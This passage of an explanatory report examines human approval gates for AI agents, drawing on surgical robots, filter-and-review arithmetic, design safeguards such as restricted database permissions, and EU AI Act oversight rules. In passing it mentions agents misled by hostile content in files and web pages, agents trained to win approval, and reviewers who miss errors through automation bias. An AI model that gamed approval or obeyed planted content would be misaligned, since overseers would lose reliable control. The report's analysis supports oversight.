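An organisation can still certify an agent for its own narrow use by fixing the model version, the kind of task and the permissions, and repeating the tests whenever any of these change. Testing is much easier than in surgery, where 300 tests would mean operating on 300 patients. The shop could run 300 rehearsals on varied copies of its database in a few days. The rehearsals would have to include the difficult cases that occur in real data, because easy ones alone would prove very little.

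### Illustration: filtering requests before review

If people have limited attention, it seems sensible to have software choose which requests they review. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. Reviewers who see all 1,000 and catch 60% of the harmful ones let 4 through. Now suppose a filter allows 900 requests by itself and sends reviewers the other 100, including 9 of the harmful ones. If reviewers catch 90% of those 9, an average of 1.9 harmful requests get through: 0.9 that reviewers miss and 1 that the filter allowed.

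| Arrangement | Harmful requests that people see | Share they catch | Harmful requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| People review all 1,000 | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Good filter, better attention | 9 | 90% | 1.9 |
| Good filter, same attention | 9 | 60% | 4.6 |
| Weaker filter, better attention | 6 | 90% | 4.6 |

The improvement depends on both the filter and the reviewers. If reviewers are only as attentive as before, the filter makes things slightly worse, because they never see the harmful requests it misses. With this filter, reviewers have to catch more than two-thirds of the harmful requests they see for the arrangement to work better than reviewing everything.

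They might well manage that, because nine in every hundred requests are now harmful instead of one. But they won't necessarily pay closer attention. People in Yan's experiment still approved almost half of the unrequested actions that a model referred to them. If the filter blocks the obviously harmful requests itself, the ones that reach people may also be harder to judge than average.

A filter may be worth having even when it lets more harm through, because it saves people from reading 900 requests. An organisation that wants the filter for safety should plant harmful requests and measure how many the filter misses and how many the reviewers catch.

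### Three views of the surgical evidence

One view is that surgery shows approval gates work. For decades, hospitals have let machines cut bone and deliver radiation following approved plans, with largely good results. Approval makes someone write the plan down before anything irreversible happens. It also gives an expert time to think, which nobody has halfway through a cut, and records who made the decision. Reviewers of radiation plans caught about two-fifths to two-thirds of errors, which makes a short check worthwhile even though it misses many.

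The weakness of this argument is that the good record comes from the whole arrangement, including the clamp on the leg, the registration, the bone monitor and the surgeon standing by. Researchers have not separated the contribution of approval from the rest, so the record does not show that an AI agent with only the approval screen, the easiest part to build, would do as well.

An approval gate could even make things worse if other people relax because of it. One interviewee in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, complains that many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is checking it. This is only an argument against relying on a gate alone.

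The opposite view is that good results in bone surgery are no reason to expect good results from approving an agent's plans. The knee robot does one job on a fixed bone, with an expert watching. An agent works from ordinary language, can use many tools, and reads files and web pages by strangers who may want to mislead it. Unlike a geometric cutting program, it may also have been trained in a way that rewards winning approval. These differences add up, since the agent's approver often has less expertise than the surgeon, more requests to review and a less exact plan, all at once.

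That is largely right about surgery's successes, but surgery's failures are still relevant. If experts who review one plan at a time can fail to notice that a scan is the wrong one, people with less training and more requests will probably miss similar mistakes. The opposite view also treats agents' tasks as all alike, but copying 200,000 records under automatic checks is in some ways easier to oversee than operating on a knee.

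A third view is that the analogy holds for tasks that are bounded and checkable. On this view, approval works when the plan states its effects, someone can test the result, and the situation stays the same for long enough. These conditions matter more than whether the machine controls a saw or a database. Approval would therefore work for the copying, and for the merging once the manager has approved an exact rule, but not for improving relations with suppliers.

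The main objection to this third view is that bounded steps can add up to something nobody approved, as in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example. The boundary therefore has to cover the whole job, including where the data came from. A more practical objection is that people want agents mostly for open-ended work, and they may be tempted to call a task bounded because they want to hand it over.

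Letting the agent explore where its actions have no consequences helps with part of this problem. It can fail and rewrite its script as often as necessary on an isolated copy of the database, without any approvals. The manager then approves one fixed script, together with its test result, before it runs on the live database. This does not work when the exploration itself affects other people, such as when the agent negotiates with suppliers by email. The third view still seems the best, because it explains why approval works well in some surgical cases and badly in others.

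### Designing approval for an agent

If approval covers a bounded task, something stronger than a written instruction has to keep the agent within those bounds while it works. The shop could give the agent a database account that can read the old table and write to the new one but cannot delete anything. The database would then reject any deletion, whatever the agent had concluded while working. MAKO's arm similarly resists the surgeon's hand at the edge of the permitted region.

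The request should also state the plan's assumptions and set a limit for each. If the rehearsal found 1,500 duplicate pairs, the manager might approve up to 1,600. The agent would stop when it reached that number and ask again, showing what had changed. The shop should choose the limits carefully, because a manager interrupted every few minutes would soon start approving requests without reading them.

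The checks need to be independent of the plan. A second AI model that reads only the first one's description of the migration can repeat its mistake, just as two people can approve the same wrong scan. A better check would give the second model the original records and the manager's request, and have it work out for itself which accounts belong together. A person should then look at the pairs on which the two models disagree.

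The shop also can't rely on a stop button or a backup it hasn't tested. Before the migration, it should restore the backup on a spare machine and time the process. If restoring takes six hours, the manager should know that approving the migration means risking a six-hour closure. The test should include stopping the agent halfway through a batch, because an abrupt stop can leave some accounts in both tables and others in neither.

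Deleting the old table should require a separate approval, perhaps a week later. If the shop blocks all reads of the old table until then, a billing program that still needs it will have failed before the deletion is approved. Surgeons in the Beijing spine operations similarly checked the thin wires on new images before inserting the larger screws. Keeping the table longer takes some storage space, but that is a very small loss compared with losing the only good copy.

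### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk for as long as they are in use. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, notice unexpected behaviour, override or reverse what it does, and stop it in a safe state. A single approval would not satisfy this requirement. The Act deals with faithful execution mainly through separate requirements on accuracy and robustness.

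The article requires only that the system's supplier enable people to "remain aware" of automation bias. Experiments on supervisors suggest that a warning does little by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act concentrates on suppliers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A company that gives one employee 300 requests a day creates a context that encourages the bias, however well the supplier has written the warning.

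Article 14 does not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed it (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

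The knee robot probably belongs with the regulated products. According to the MDCG (2025), a group of medical-device authorities from EU countries, medical AI is high-risk if it is a device or a safety component of one and an independent body has to assess it, as is required for all but the lowest-risk devices. RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reports that AI controlling a surgical robot is one example. But the EU AI Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output. A robot that follows a fixed path might not count as AI, even if the software that planned the path does.

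Medical-device rules already apply to such a robot whether or not it counts as AI, and they require the manufacturer to obtain the independent assessment before selling it for its stated purpose. No comparable rules apply to the shop's agent. It would probably not be high-risk under the AI Act either, because managing a shop's customer accounts is not one of the listed uses and has little to do with product safety. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) excludes purely financial loss from the dangers that make AI a safety component.

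Whether the agent is high-risk could depend on its purpose. If the supplier sold it for sorting job applications, it would probably be high-risk. Under the non-binding draft guidelines, an agent can also be high-risk if its supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The European Commission adds that a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes those uses.

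Adding an approval gate does not take a system out of the high-risk category because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, human involvement does not change what the system is for. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that the guidelines assess complex and agentic systems as a whole, so a supplier could not avoid the rules by dividing an agent into harmless-looking parts.

Agents that control machinery will come under different rules. The amending law moved machinery out of the AI Act's full high-risk regime, and under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

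Medical devices may go the same way. In December 2025 the Commission proposed easing the AI Act's direct requirements for them (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted for a version that largely keeps the Commission's wider reform of the device rules (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent tests and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such tests, but the concern is reasonable for robots that cut to an approved plan, because a surgeon cannot tell from the plan whether the robot will follow it.
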